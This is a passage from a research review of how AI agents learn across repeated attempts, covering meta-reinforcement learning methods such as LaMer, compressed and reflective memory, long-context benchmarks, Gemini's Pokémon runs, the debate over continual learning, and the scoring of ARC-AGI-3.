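| Up to 6 | improvement stops after about 13 attempts | no better |
| Up to 24 | better in later attempts | best, with improvement over more than 30 minutes |

Training length had the larger effect, and longer training helped even when the memory stayed the same. The researchers conclude that it taught the agent better ways to explore and refine its solutions. This makes sense, since an agent that never gets more than six attempts has no reason to try something that helps only on the tenth. More memory alone had no effect, because the agent had no chance to learn how to use it.

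This is compatible with the previous result, where a longer memory raised the scores of agents trained on no more than six attempts, because the two experiments changed the memory in different ways. Raising M adds entries to the cache, so state size and span grow together. Skipping steps spreads the same number of entries over a period four times as long, so only the span grows. Six attempts of the longest kind take 1,800 steps and 24 take 7,200. The original span therefore already covered everything that a six-attempt agent met in training, and a longer span could help only an agent whose training had filled it.

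If the same holds for language models, a larger context window will help less when all of a model's training runs were short. These experiments don't test that, since AdA learned from scratch in one simulated world and had no language model.

### Compressing the older attempts

Processing a long raw history takes a lot of computation, because the computation in a standard transformer grows with the square of the context length. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) kept the imitation method of Laskin and colleagues but compressed all of the history except the most recent steps.

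Their agent collects raw steps until a buffer is full. A second transformer then condenses the buffer, along with the previous summary, into 15 to 60 latent tokens. A latent token is a list of numbers that sits in the context like any other token but does not stand for a single event. If z is the old summary, c the new candidate and δ a small learned correction, the update is

z ← (1 − g) · z + g · (c + δ)

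Each entry in the summary has a gate g, a number between 0 and 1. An entry keeps its old content when g is near 0 and takes the new content when g is near 1. The agent keeps the last few raw steps, empties the rest of the buffer and continues.

This closely resembles compaction in a language model agent, except that the summary is made of numbers instead of text and training shapes it directly. The researchers train the compressor to reduce errors in the actions the agent predicts after a compression, so the summary tends to keep whatever helps later decisions.

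A learner needs only one attempt in full detail, rather than two to four, if it has a good summary of the rest, at least in rooms where the essential facts are one or two locations. In Dark Room, Ma and colleagues gave the uncompressed version a window of 80 steps, or four attempts. The compressed version had a buffer of 25 steps, just over one attempt, and 15 latent tokens, yet it scored higher with about a fifth of the computation. It also scored higher in Dark Key-to-Door, with a buffer of 52 steps against a window of 100. A raw window apparently has to span several attempts because it stores them inefficiently.

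A bandit with an interruption shows the effect of span more clearly. The agent pulls arms 50 times, takes random actions that earn nothing for 50 steps, and then pulls the same arms 50 more times. A version with a 50-step window lost all its early pulls during the interruption and had to explore again. A version with a 300-step window and a version with compressed memory both kept what they had learned, and the compressed one had less regret.

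The researchers then lengthened the interruption to 100 and 200 steps, although training had only included interruptions of 50. The compressed version still matched UCB, the algorithm it had learned to imitate. The version with the long window did much worse. Its window could just hold the longest sequence, which was 300 steps, but the network made poor use of the early pulls. A likely cause is that it marks each position in the context with numbers learned in training, and it had never trained on positions beyond step 150. As with AdA, memory beyond the range covered in training was of little use.

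Compression made training harder. After 20,000 updates to prepare the compressor, the compressed version needed about 60,000 more to reach its best performance on the interrupted bandit, and it converged more slowly than either uncompressed version. Corrections also have to pass backwards through a chain of summaries to improve the earliest one. Ma and colleagues call the resulting instability over long histories a key limitation.

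#### One summary per attempt

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, use one kind of memory within an attempt and another between attempts. Within an attempt, the memory is a small model inside the agent. At every step the agent adjusts this model by gradient descent, so that it gets better at predicting one version of the current input from another:

M(t) = M(t−1) − η · ∇ℓ( M(t−1) )

M stands for the small model's weights, ℓ for its prediction error and η for the size of the adjustment. After training, M keeps changing while all the other weights stay fixed, so M is part of the agent's state even though it consists of weights. The researchers chose gradient descent as the rule for updating M, so training did not have to discover the whole learning procedure. When an attempt ends, the agent stores a single vector summarizing it and resets M. The agent can look up the summaries of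 all earlier attempts, so each stored vector extends its memory span by one attempt.

The researchers tested the agent in a maze with a reward only at the goal, so an attempt mostly shows where the goal is not. The agent visited 45 per cent of the maze, compared with 33 and 25 per cent for two transformer agents. One transformer covered exactly the same ground in every attempt, so it made no visible use of its failures. All three agents trained for only 1.5 million steps, and the transformers used their default settings, so longer training or better tuning might narrow the gap.

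In a further test of how much the summaries depend on the memory within each attempt, Najar and colleagues switched off the updates to M but kept the summaries. On a task where a robot arm must push an object to a hidden goal, success in the first attempt fell sharply. It rose over later attempts as summaries accumulated, but after 25 attempts it was still below the full agent's. Performance in the maze also dropped a lot. On a set of tasks where the agent could observe the goal and only had to recognize the kind of task, switching off the updates made almost no difference.

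## A language model trained to learn across attempts

A language model can write a summary of an attempt as ordinary text, then read it during the next attempt. People built agents that worked this way before anyone trained a model to do it. In *Reflexion* (2023), the agent turned the success signal or score from each attempt into a short written summary and added it to its context for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this put it 22 percentage points ahead of strong baselines on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model's weights never changed, so the method depended on the model's existing ability to diagnose its own mistakes.

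Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained that skill with reinforcement learning. Their method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at the same task instance. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, and the main results cover three tasks:

- In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a six-by-six board. It can see everything, but one wrong push can leave a box stuck for good.
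- In MineSweeper, it opens the safe cells of a six-by-six board that hides three mines, using numbers that show how many mines are next to each opened cell.
- In Webshop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that meets a written request.

After a failed attempt, the model reviews what it did for mistakes and writes an improved plan. The next attempt starts from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the context. A success ends the sequence.

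### Credit for later success

Ordinary agent training scores each attempt alone. A failed attempt earns nothing, even if it uncovers the fact that the agent needs to succeed next time. LaMer also gives each action a share of the reward from later attempts. For an action at step t of attempt n, the return is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ_{m>n} γ^(m−n) · g(m, 0)

Here g(n, t) is the reward from step t to the end of attempt n, g(m, 0) is the total reward of a later attempt m, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (Rewards within an attempt have a separate discount factor, which the examples below omit.) By default γ is 0.6, and a success earns a reward of 10. A failed first attempt gets a credit of 6 if the second attempt succeeds, and 3.6 if the second fails and the third succeeds.

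An invented example shows how this can make exploration worthwhile. Suppose one agent always chooses the moves that look best and has a 40 per cent chance of winning each attempt. Another uses its first attempt to test things, so its chance of winning is 20 per cent on that attempt and 80 per cent on each later one. If only the first attempt counted, the expected rewards would be 4 and 2, so training would favour the first agent. With γ at 0.6, the expected returns over the whole sequence are about 6.0 and 6.3, so training would favour the second. With γ at 0.3, they are 4.8 and 4.0, which favours the first again. In the real experiments, a γ of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper benefited from 0.9.

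Outer training shapes the reflections in the same way. A reflection earns no reward when the model writes it, but if the model's next attempt turns out better than comparable ones, training makes the wording of that reflection more likely. Nobody has to supply examples of good reflections or judge whether a reflection is true. An earlier method, *Re-ReST* (2024), trained a model to reflect by imitating examples that the models themselves had generated, then used that model's output to train the agent.

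### Results over three attempts

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several standard training algorithms. The best of these was GiGPO, which LaMer also used to update its weights. Both methods learned from the same number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of task instances solved within one, two or three attempts.

| Training | Attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
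| Ordinary (GiGPO) | 1 | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| | 2 | 43.6 | 54.9 | 74.6 |
| | 3 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary, with memory at test | 3 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer | 1 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| | 2 | 52.0 | 66.4 | 84.4 |
| | 3 | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse than the ordinarily trained agent on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop but overtook it on the second. LaMer solved 40 per cent of the MineSweeper boards it had failed at first on its second try, compared with 6 per cent for the ordinarily trained agent.

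That comparison is not entirely fair, because the ordinarily trained agent could not see its earlier attempts, so its second and third tries were fresh starts. Ordinary training had also made its play less varied, so it often repeated the same moves. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues also gave this agent its earlier attempts and reflections, and the fourth row of the table shows the results. LaMer's lead shrank from 11.8 points to 8.0 on Sokoban and from 19.3 to 14.0 on MineSweeper, and it grew slightly on Webshop, so most of the advantage came from the training.

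Memory without training did very little for the small Qwen3-4B model. With Reflexion, it solved 12.1 per cent of the Sokoban boards within three attempts, against 12.9 per cent with a plain prompt. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, had mixed results after LaMer training. On MineSweeper, its success rate rose from 47.7 to 65.6 per cent over three attempts. On Sokoban, it reached 20.3 per cent, against 6.3 per cent with ordinary training, but it had already reached 17.6 per cent on the first attempt, so nearly all of that lead came from better play at the start rather than learning between attempts.

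LaMer changes two things at once: the agent trains with its earlier attempts in view, and it receives credit for later success. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*. Their agent, built on a model with seven billion weights, answers questions by searching Wikipedia, then reflects and answers again. At test time it is never told whether an answer was right. With full credit for later answers, it averaged 46.0 per cent over seven sets of questions. With the discount set to zero, so that each answer earned only its own reward, it averaged 43.8. An ordinarily trained agent scored 42.1 in one of their tables and 43.5 in another. Most of the gain depended on the credit, at least on these questions.

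### Full histories and reflections

By default, LaMer's memory contains both the full history of each earlier attempt and the reflection on it. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two. These are the percentages solved within three attempts:

| Memory between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
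| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best on every task. Adding the histories made almost no difference on Sokoban but lowered the score by 6.1 points on MineSweeper and 3.7 on Webshop. This is odd because the model writes the reflection from the history, so the reflection can contain almost nothing about the attempt that the history lacks. An ideal learner would do at least as well with the history as without it, so the loss must come from what this model can do with the text, or from what training can teach it to do.

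The agent trained with histories alone solved 34.8 per cent of Sokoban boards within three attempts, so its first-attempt score cannot have been higher than that. The agent given ordinary training solved 41.6 per cent on the first attempt. No agent has any memory to read at that point, so difficulty in reading old attempts cannot directly explain the lower score. Training with histories alone seems to have produced a weaker Sokoban player overall, although a single training run could also have gone badly by chance. The 21.6-point gap between histories and reflections therefore does not measure only how useful each kind of memory is to an agent that reads it.

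### Why the reflections did better

Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that reflections give "more concise and focused guidance", but several other explanations also fit the results in the same table.

The pattern across tasks does not support length as the main explanation, although a long context might distract the model, or run past a limit and lose its end. If length were the main problem, reflections should have helped most on Webshop, where each turn brings a page of product text. They helped least there in percentage points, and removed about the same share of failures on all three tasks, roughly a third compared with histories alone. Sokoban histories are also short. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, later re-ran LaMer on the same model, with at most 7 turns per attempt and 4,096 tokens of prompt for Sokoban, and 12 turns and 8,192 tokens for Webshop. Because Sokoban boards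 are tiny, two complete attempts with a board at every turn would take perhaps 1,500 tokens.

Another possible explanation is that reflecting gives the model time to think. LaMer ran Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, so the model wrote only brief reasoning before each action. Agents with reflections had an extra response between attempts to review their mistakes and plan the next try. Agents with only histories had to repeat this review and planning before every move. In Sokoban, where nothing is hidden, success on a second attempt depends mostly on planning.

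The best evidence for this explanation comes from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3 models over three attempts with raw histories and thinking on, but no reflection step. The training used five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and the tests used two others, a maze and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence. The model with eight billion weights succeeded on the third attempt in 55 per cent of mazes and 59 per cent of Mastermind games. Ordinary training on the same five games gave 45 and 21 per cent, and the original model scored 22 and 27. Before its third attempt at one maze, the trained model in effect wrote its own reflection by reviewing its first two failures in its thinking, and it then took a turn it had not tried. Raw histories can therefore support learning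 if the model is able to think through them, although these results cannot be compared directly with LaMer's because the games differ.

A model's strength also affects how much material is useful to it. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) collected short written lessons from agents' past runs and gave them to the same models on new tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The weakest model they examined closely, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9 per cent of tasks without lessons, 51.2 per cent with all 199 lessons and 55.4 per cent with about 29 selected for the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 started at 79.8 per cent and kept improving as the researchers added lessons, reaching 89.3 per cent with all 191. This is only indirect evidence about LaMer, because nobody trained these models to use the lessons and every entry was already a summary. But it suggests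 that the advantage of short, focused memory may fade as models improve.

Even small models sometimes benefit from more history. When Xiao and colleagues kept only the most recent attempt in their search agent's context, the agent's average score over the seven question sets fell from 46.0 to 44.5 per cent. The earlier attempts contained documents the agent had found, which could still help it answer.

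Another possible explanation is that the reflections are not memories in the full sense. Outer training rewards any text that improves the next attempt, so it would reward advice that suits every Sokoban board even if that advice ignored what had just happened. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) addresses this risk. It trains a model to read a batch of attempts and write new instructions for the agent, and uses different types of task for training and testing, because otherwise the model could memorize one good set of instructions and repeat it. Jiang and colleagues print a MineSweeper reflection that raises the same concern. It recommends a cell because no opened cell is next to it, then names an opened cell next to it. The reasoning is wrong, but the reflection also lists particular cells to open, and a later attempt could use that list whether or not the reasons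 make sense.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations: training LaMer on histories alone with thinking on, and swapping reflections between boards. If reflections contain real memories, one from the wrong board should be of little use. On current evidence, focus is probably part of the answer, but the time to think and the small model deserve at least as much weight. The result is therefore weak support for a general rule that agents should discard their histories.

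### Replications and larger models

The one independent re-run of LaMer came out mixed. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking on and obtained these success rates, in per cent:

| Training | Sokoban | Webshop | ALFWorld | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GiGPO) | 71.9 | 79.7 | 88.3 | 41.4 | 65.6 |
| LaMer | 68.8 | 70.3 | 89.8 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| MAGE | 77.3 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 67.2 | 65.6 |

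In tests by Yang and colleagues, LaMer was well ahead at tic-tac-toe and slightly ahead on ALFWorld, but it did worse than ordinary training on Sokoban and Webshop, two of the tasks in its own paper. The conditions differed from that paper's, since Yang and colleagues let agents continue past three attempts in some tests. They were also promoting a rival method, and groups seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Even so, the lead LaMer's paper reported on Sokoban and Webshop seems to depend on details of the set-up.

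MAGE, their own method, stores only reflections and rewards the improvement from one attempt to the next. Before discounting, these improvements add up to the score of the last attempt, so an early success adds nothing to the total unless the agent repeats it on the last attempt. On Webshop, the agent went from 66.4 per cent on its first attempt to 100 per cent by the fifth. When the researchers replaced this reward with LaMer's, the agent gained only about 0.8 points on Webshop, where Jiang and colleagues had measured a gain of 21.

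Larger models seem to gain more from this kind of training. Lin and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and success on the unfamiliar games rose with size, most on the third attempt. First-attempt scores hardly improved. The largest model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers had not trained this way. They picked the best version of each model by its third-attempt score on the test games, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use.

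They also counted how many new squares the eight-billion-parameter model entered on its second try at a maze after failing the first. The original model entered 1.64 on average, the ordinarily trained one 4.11 and the one trained across attempts 4.69, so ordinary training accounts for most of the extra exploration. Since the two trained models differed more in how often they reached the goal, training across attempts may mainly have improved how the model used what it found.

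A model with fourteen billion weights is still small, and the strongest models may need less training of this kind because they can already reflect usefully. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested untrained memory methods over repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. On its measure of improvement, Reflexion gained 3.6 points with GPT-5 Mini and an average of 10.0 across GPT-5 Mini, Kimi K3 and Opus 5, which implies an average of about 13 for the two stronger models. *Meta-TTL* (2026) keeps the acting model's weights fixed and learns a prompt for a second model, which advises the first between attempts. Under one learned prompt, the adviser must keep verified facts apart from untested hypotheses and choose one main experiment for the next attempt. A note written this way records how sure the agent is, unlike the bandit player's note "A is better".

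### Repeating the same puzzle

LaMer's attempts all start from the same initial state, so a reflection can be little more than a corrected list of moves, which would be useless on another board. The skill of producing such a list does transfer to some extent. On harder boards than those in training, LaMer stayed ahead of ordinary training by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. After training on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, it solved 81.0 per cent of instances of one new kind and 50.2 per cent of another, against 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for ordinary training. But a coding agent seldom restarts a job from an identical state, so the lessons it needs, such as running the tests one at a time, have to remain useful after the files have changed.

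The model also reflects only on failures, because a success ends the sequence. As a result, it is never trained to record what worked for later use. It reads at most two short reflections, so it never has to decide which old lesson to drop.

The limit came much sooner with raw histories. Lin and colleagues chose games of at most ten steps and still stopped at three attempts, because the complete record had to fit in a context window of 32,768 tokens. Any training run that exceeded this window was cut off and earned no reward.

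## What a model can learn from a million-token context

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can take in about a million tokens, roughly thirty times the limit that stopped Lin's group at three attempts. A harness can therefore leave many hours of work in the context before it has to delete or summarize anything. A larger window doesn't by itself make an agent learn more, because fitting a text in the context, finding an item in it and changing behaviour based on the whole text are different abilities.

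Suppose the coding agent's context contains the logs of two hundred test runs, thirty of which failed. The agent can hold the logs if its window is large enough. It can find information in them if it can answer a question such as "What error did run 57 give?" It learns from them if it notices, without being asked, that two tests interfere with each other, and runs the tests one at a time from then on. Companies advertise how much their windows hold, and most long-context benchmarks measure how well a model finds information.

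### Finding an item

OpenAI uses a test called MRCR to measure how well a model finds information in a long context. The eight-needle version hides eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, in a long artificial conversation, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, for example the third. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100 per cent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on those of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. OpenAI ran the tests itself and reported each model's best score at any effort setting.

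Progress has been fast. On Google's eight-needle version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0 per cent at up to 128,000 tokens but 16.4 per cent at a million, according to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The two versions differ, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

A perfect score on a retrieval test does not establish that a model can learn from its context. If the context lists the results of 10,000 pulls in a bandit problem, the model can quote the result of pull 6,214 by finding one line. To choose the next arm well, it needs the wins and losses of every arm, which no single line contains. A retrieval question also specifies what to look for, whereas a working agent has to recognize without being prompted that something from five hours ago matters now. Games with unexplained rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, come closer to testing this ability.

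Finding is still necessary, since an agent that cannot find its old failures cannot use them.

### Learning from thousands of examples

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that includes six tasks meant to test learning. In five of them, the model receives thousands of sentences, each labeled with a number. In one task, the sentences are customers' messages to a bank, and the labels stand for 77 things a customer might want. The model isn't told what the numbers mean and has to work it out from the examples. The examples total about 103,000 tokens and arrive in chunks, in shuffled order, with an instruction to memorize them. The model then has to label 100 new sentences.

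In the sixth task, the model gets over a thousand conversations about films, 1.44 million tokens in all, and has to recommend films to someone new. The score depends on how many of the right films are among its first five recommendations.

Hu and colleagues compared models that kept the text in context, truncating it once the window was full, with systems that stored the text elsewhere and retrieved a selection for each question. The last three rows of the table are systems of the second kind, all running on GPT-4o-mini: BM25, a keyword search; MemGPT, which moves text between the context and an outside store; and Mem0, which saves facts about the user. Scores are percentages.

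| System | Window (tokens) | Labelling | Films | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200,000 | 89.4 | 18.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 400,000 | 84.0 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 128,000 | 82.0 | 15.1 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 million | 84.0 | 8.7 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 million | 75.6 | 16.7 | 46.2 |
| BM25 | outside store | 75.4 | 13.6 | 44.5 |
| MemGPT | outside store | 67.6 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
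| Mem0 | outside store | 32.4 | 10.0 | 21.2 |

GPT-4o-mini did better on average with the text in its context than with any of the outside stores. Models with larger windows did not clearly do better than those with smaller ones. On the film task, where the text was too long for any of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash could keep about two thirds of the conversations and GPT-4o-mini less than a tenth, yet Gemini scored lower. The models' training data also included information about films, so part of these scores may not come from the context.

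Hu and colleagues argue that retrieval brings back only parts of the past and therefore cannot support learning from all of it. Their results suggest, however, that labelling seldom requires all of it. When the keyword search returned only two chunks, about 8 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o-mini still labelled 67.8 per cent of the sentences correctly. A message about a lost card resembles other messages about lost cards, and a model that finds a few of those can copy their label. A good part of the labelling score therefore measures how well similar examples are found. Similar wording is probably a poorer guide in the two sets whose labels stand for types of question. On those sets, the keyword search fell 11 and 13 points behind the full context, compared with 3 or 4 points on the others.

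Like the image experiments of Kirsch's group, these tasks require no exploration, because every example includes the right answer. The newest model in the comparison is GPT-5-mini, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a model replaces old information with new. The model receives a numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and has to use the later version. Some questions require combining facts, such as where a person's spouse died. On these, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 80 per cent with a list of 6,000 tokens and 14 per cent with one of 32,000, although both fit easily in its context window. An agent faces the same problem whenever something it learned earlier stops being true.

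### Why accuracy falls as the context grows

The longer list contains more text and more facts that a model could mistake for the right one. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates these two causes. It tested five open models from four families, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, on questions whose answers were present in the context. With neutral filler around the answer, four of the models got 97 to 100 per cent right at up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so at up to 32,000. When statements worded like the answer replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

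The way transformers read their context suggests why. The network gives each earlier item a score and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. In a simplified case, where the needed item scores Δ higher than each of n others, its share is

a = 1 / (1 + n · e^(−Δ))

In an invented example with 32,000 tokens of filler and a Δ of 15, the needed item keeps 99 per cent of the attention. With only 500 look-alikes and a Δ of 1, it keeps about 0.5 per cent. A real model makes many such calculations in every layer, but over 126,473 trials the attention left on the answer accounted for 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in the models' performance, while length accounted for 2 to 8 per cent.

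Earlier researchers had blamed length itself for the loss of accuracy, partly because accuracy fell even when a mask stopped the model from attending to the extra tokens. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* weakens that argument. In its retrieval test, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all, so the mask itself seems to cause the drop.

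These are very small models, and the evidence on larger ones is less clear. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every model did worse at the longer length. When asked about things that were not in the documents, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer 42 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54 per cent at 128,000, while GLM 4.5 Air went from 3 to 12 per cent. Longer documents also contain more competing material, so this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of length itself.

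Padding did much less harm to two stronger models. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested them on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI collection and padded the context with other puzzles, without solutions. As the context grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2 to 42.0 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 28.2 to 24.6. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with only ten runs at each length, the real loss could still be about five points for GPT-5.5 and eight for GPT-5.4.

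If competition between similar passages is the main problem, it affects agents badly, and a larger window adds more such passages. An agent's context consists largely of similar text, such as hundreds of test logs in the same format and several versions of the same file, of which only the last is correct.

Long contexts can also make a model explore less, which leaves it with less experience to learn from. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four flagship models on long searches for information. Long before the window was full, the models gave up or offered wrong answers that they marked as uncertain, even on easy or moderately difficult questions. Seven methods of trimming or restructuring the context helped mainly by keeping it shorter, which led the models to continue searching.

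### Gemini plays Pokémon

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer not affiliated with Google, began streaming a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The game takes a person dozens of hours and requires the player to remember places, items and goals. *Gemini 2.5* describes how Zhang's harness handled the history:

- The context held the most recent actions in full.
- Every 100 turns, a summary replaced them and stayed in the context.
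- Every 1,000 turns, the agent compressed the existing summaries again.

The harness also automatically mapped each explored square and counted the visits to it, so this part of the memory didn't depend on the model. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini reviewed the same context and pointed out mistakes.

Gemini finished the game after 813 hours. A second run took 406.5 hours, but the shorter time doesn't measure learning, because Zhang had changed the harness throughout the first run, and the second used the finished harness with a newer version of the model.

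Google reports that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, in a window that could hold a million, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation "anecdotal", and it comes from one game and one harness. With more than 100,000 tokens in context, the same model also found routes of up to 150 steps through mazes. So it could use a long context to solve a well-defined problem, but had more trouble deciding what to do next given a long history of its own actions.

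A likely explanation is that language models learn in training to continue a text the way it has been going. That worked well for the agent Laskin's group trained, whose training histories showed steady improvement. Gemini's history was full of failed attempts to get past a guard, which may have made another such attempt the most likely continuation. Each repetition adds another example to the context. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Pokémon runs.

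Summaries could make the problem worse. Gemini sometimes played as if it needed an item called Tea, which exists only in later versions of the game, and spent many hours looking for it. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for false information getting into the goals and summaries, where it could take a very long time to remove. By the time the error was in the summaries, they had replaced the events that might have corrected it.

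Astra's retrieval scores don't show whether newer models still repeat themselves like this, because Gemini's difficulty was with planning rather than retrieval. The search experiments show that flagship models of 2026 still behaved worse as their contexts grew, but they gave up instead of repeating themselves.

### Longer contexts or continual learning

People who disagree about how soon AI will do most office work often disagree about whether a longer context can substitute for continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job over months. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast that the lack of continual learning is a fundamental limit. He argued that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up many small improvements. Patel granted that models do some of this within a session.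 When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad. After he had rewritten several paragraphs, it began to make good ones, but it lost that understanding when the session ended.

Patel did not think written notes could preserve what a model learns in context. He compared the approach to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt, sending them away at the first mistake and handing written advice to the next student. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the advice became. Much of what experience teaches cannot be put into words, so summaries and instructions leave it out. Patel had also seen Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had omitted the reason for it.

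This is a strong argument against relying on summaries, but a weaker one against long contexts, which keep the experience itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended long contexts in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that models have less to learn on the job because they start with far broader knowledge than any employee, and that they can learn the rest in context, where a million tokens "can be days of human learning". He described this learning as similar to a person's, but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read it into its context and start work. He thought training and context together might be enough for AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he was not sure.

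Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code is a written record of what earlier workers learned, and few other jobs have one. His video editors know things about his taste that nobody has written down, so a model could not read them on its first day. It would have to learn them from months of feedback, which would not fit in a million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would get through a million tokens in about 50 hours. Six months of full-time reading would come to about 20 million tokens, and a video editor takes in far more than text.

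According to Amodei, the only obstacles to longer contexts are engineering ones. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and find the memory to run them. For example, a hypothetical but ordinary transformer might have 60 layers and store 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each layer for each token, at two bytes per number. A single conversation would then need about 246 gigabytes at a million tokens and 4.9 terabytes at 20 million.

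Amodei also suggested that models may lose quality in long contexts because developers train them on short ones and then let customers use longer ones. This agrees with the experiments on small networks, where memory beyond the range covered in training was of little use. Training length cannot be the whole explanation, because look-alike statements ruined accuracy at lengths where neutral filler did no harm. Training on long contexts takes a lot of computation. Patel suggested that the same amount of computation would cover fewer examples if they were longer, but the conversation moved on before Amodei answered.

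Each of them is most convincing about the cases he had in mind. Where the relevant experience already exists as text, a long context can replace much of what a newcomer would have to learn. Where an agent has to gain the experience itself, the evidence is thin, since none of the tests above gives a model even days of feedback. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a mid-2025 reply to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the main obstacle for AI systems on most useful tasks was something other than learning on the job. In software, he said, they mostly failed because they got confused or were poor agents. As agents improve in these other ways, learning may become the main limit.

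Another approach, called test-time training, stores experience in the model's weights by continuing to adjust them while the model works.

In 2025 Patel put even odds on an AI learning any office job as well as a person does by 2032. In a December 2025 update quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought matching human learning might take another five to ten years. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years. Asked when an AI editor with six months' experience would be as good as a human one, he guessed one to three years, but called it a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing".

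## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with different memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, released it in March 2026. Two of OpenAI's models now have scores from harnesses that keep different parts of a model's history, so we can see how the scores change when the memory changes and the weights stay the same.

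### Learning a game by playing it

The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules that earlier levels introduced. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it without having played it before. By "humans can solve 100%", the foundation means that every game met this standard, though many individual players did not finish.

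The score depends on levels completed and on actions used. If a typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level's score is

S = min( (h/a)², 1.15 )

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A game's score is the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent has completed. Agents that play very differently can therefore get similar scores. In a game of six levels, an agent that plays the first three as efficiently as a human and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29 per cent, while an agent that finishes all six with twice the human number of actions scores 25 per cent.

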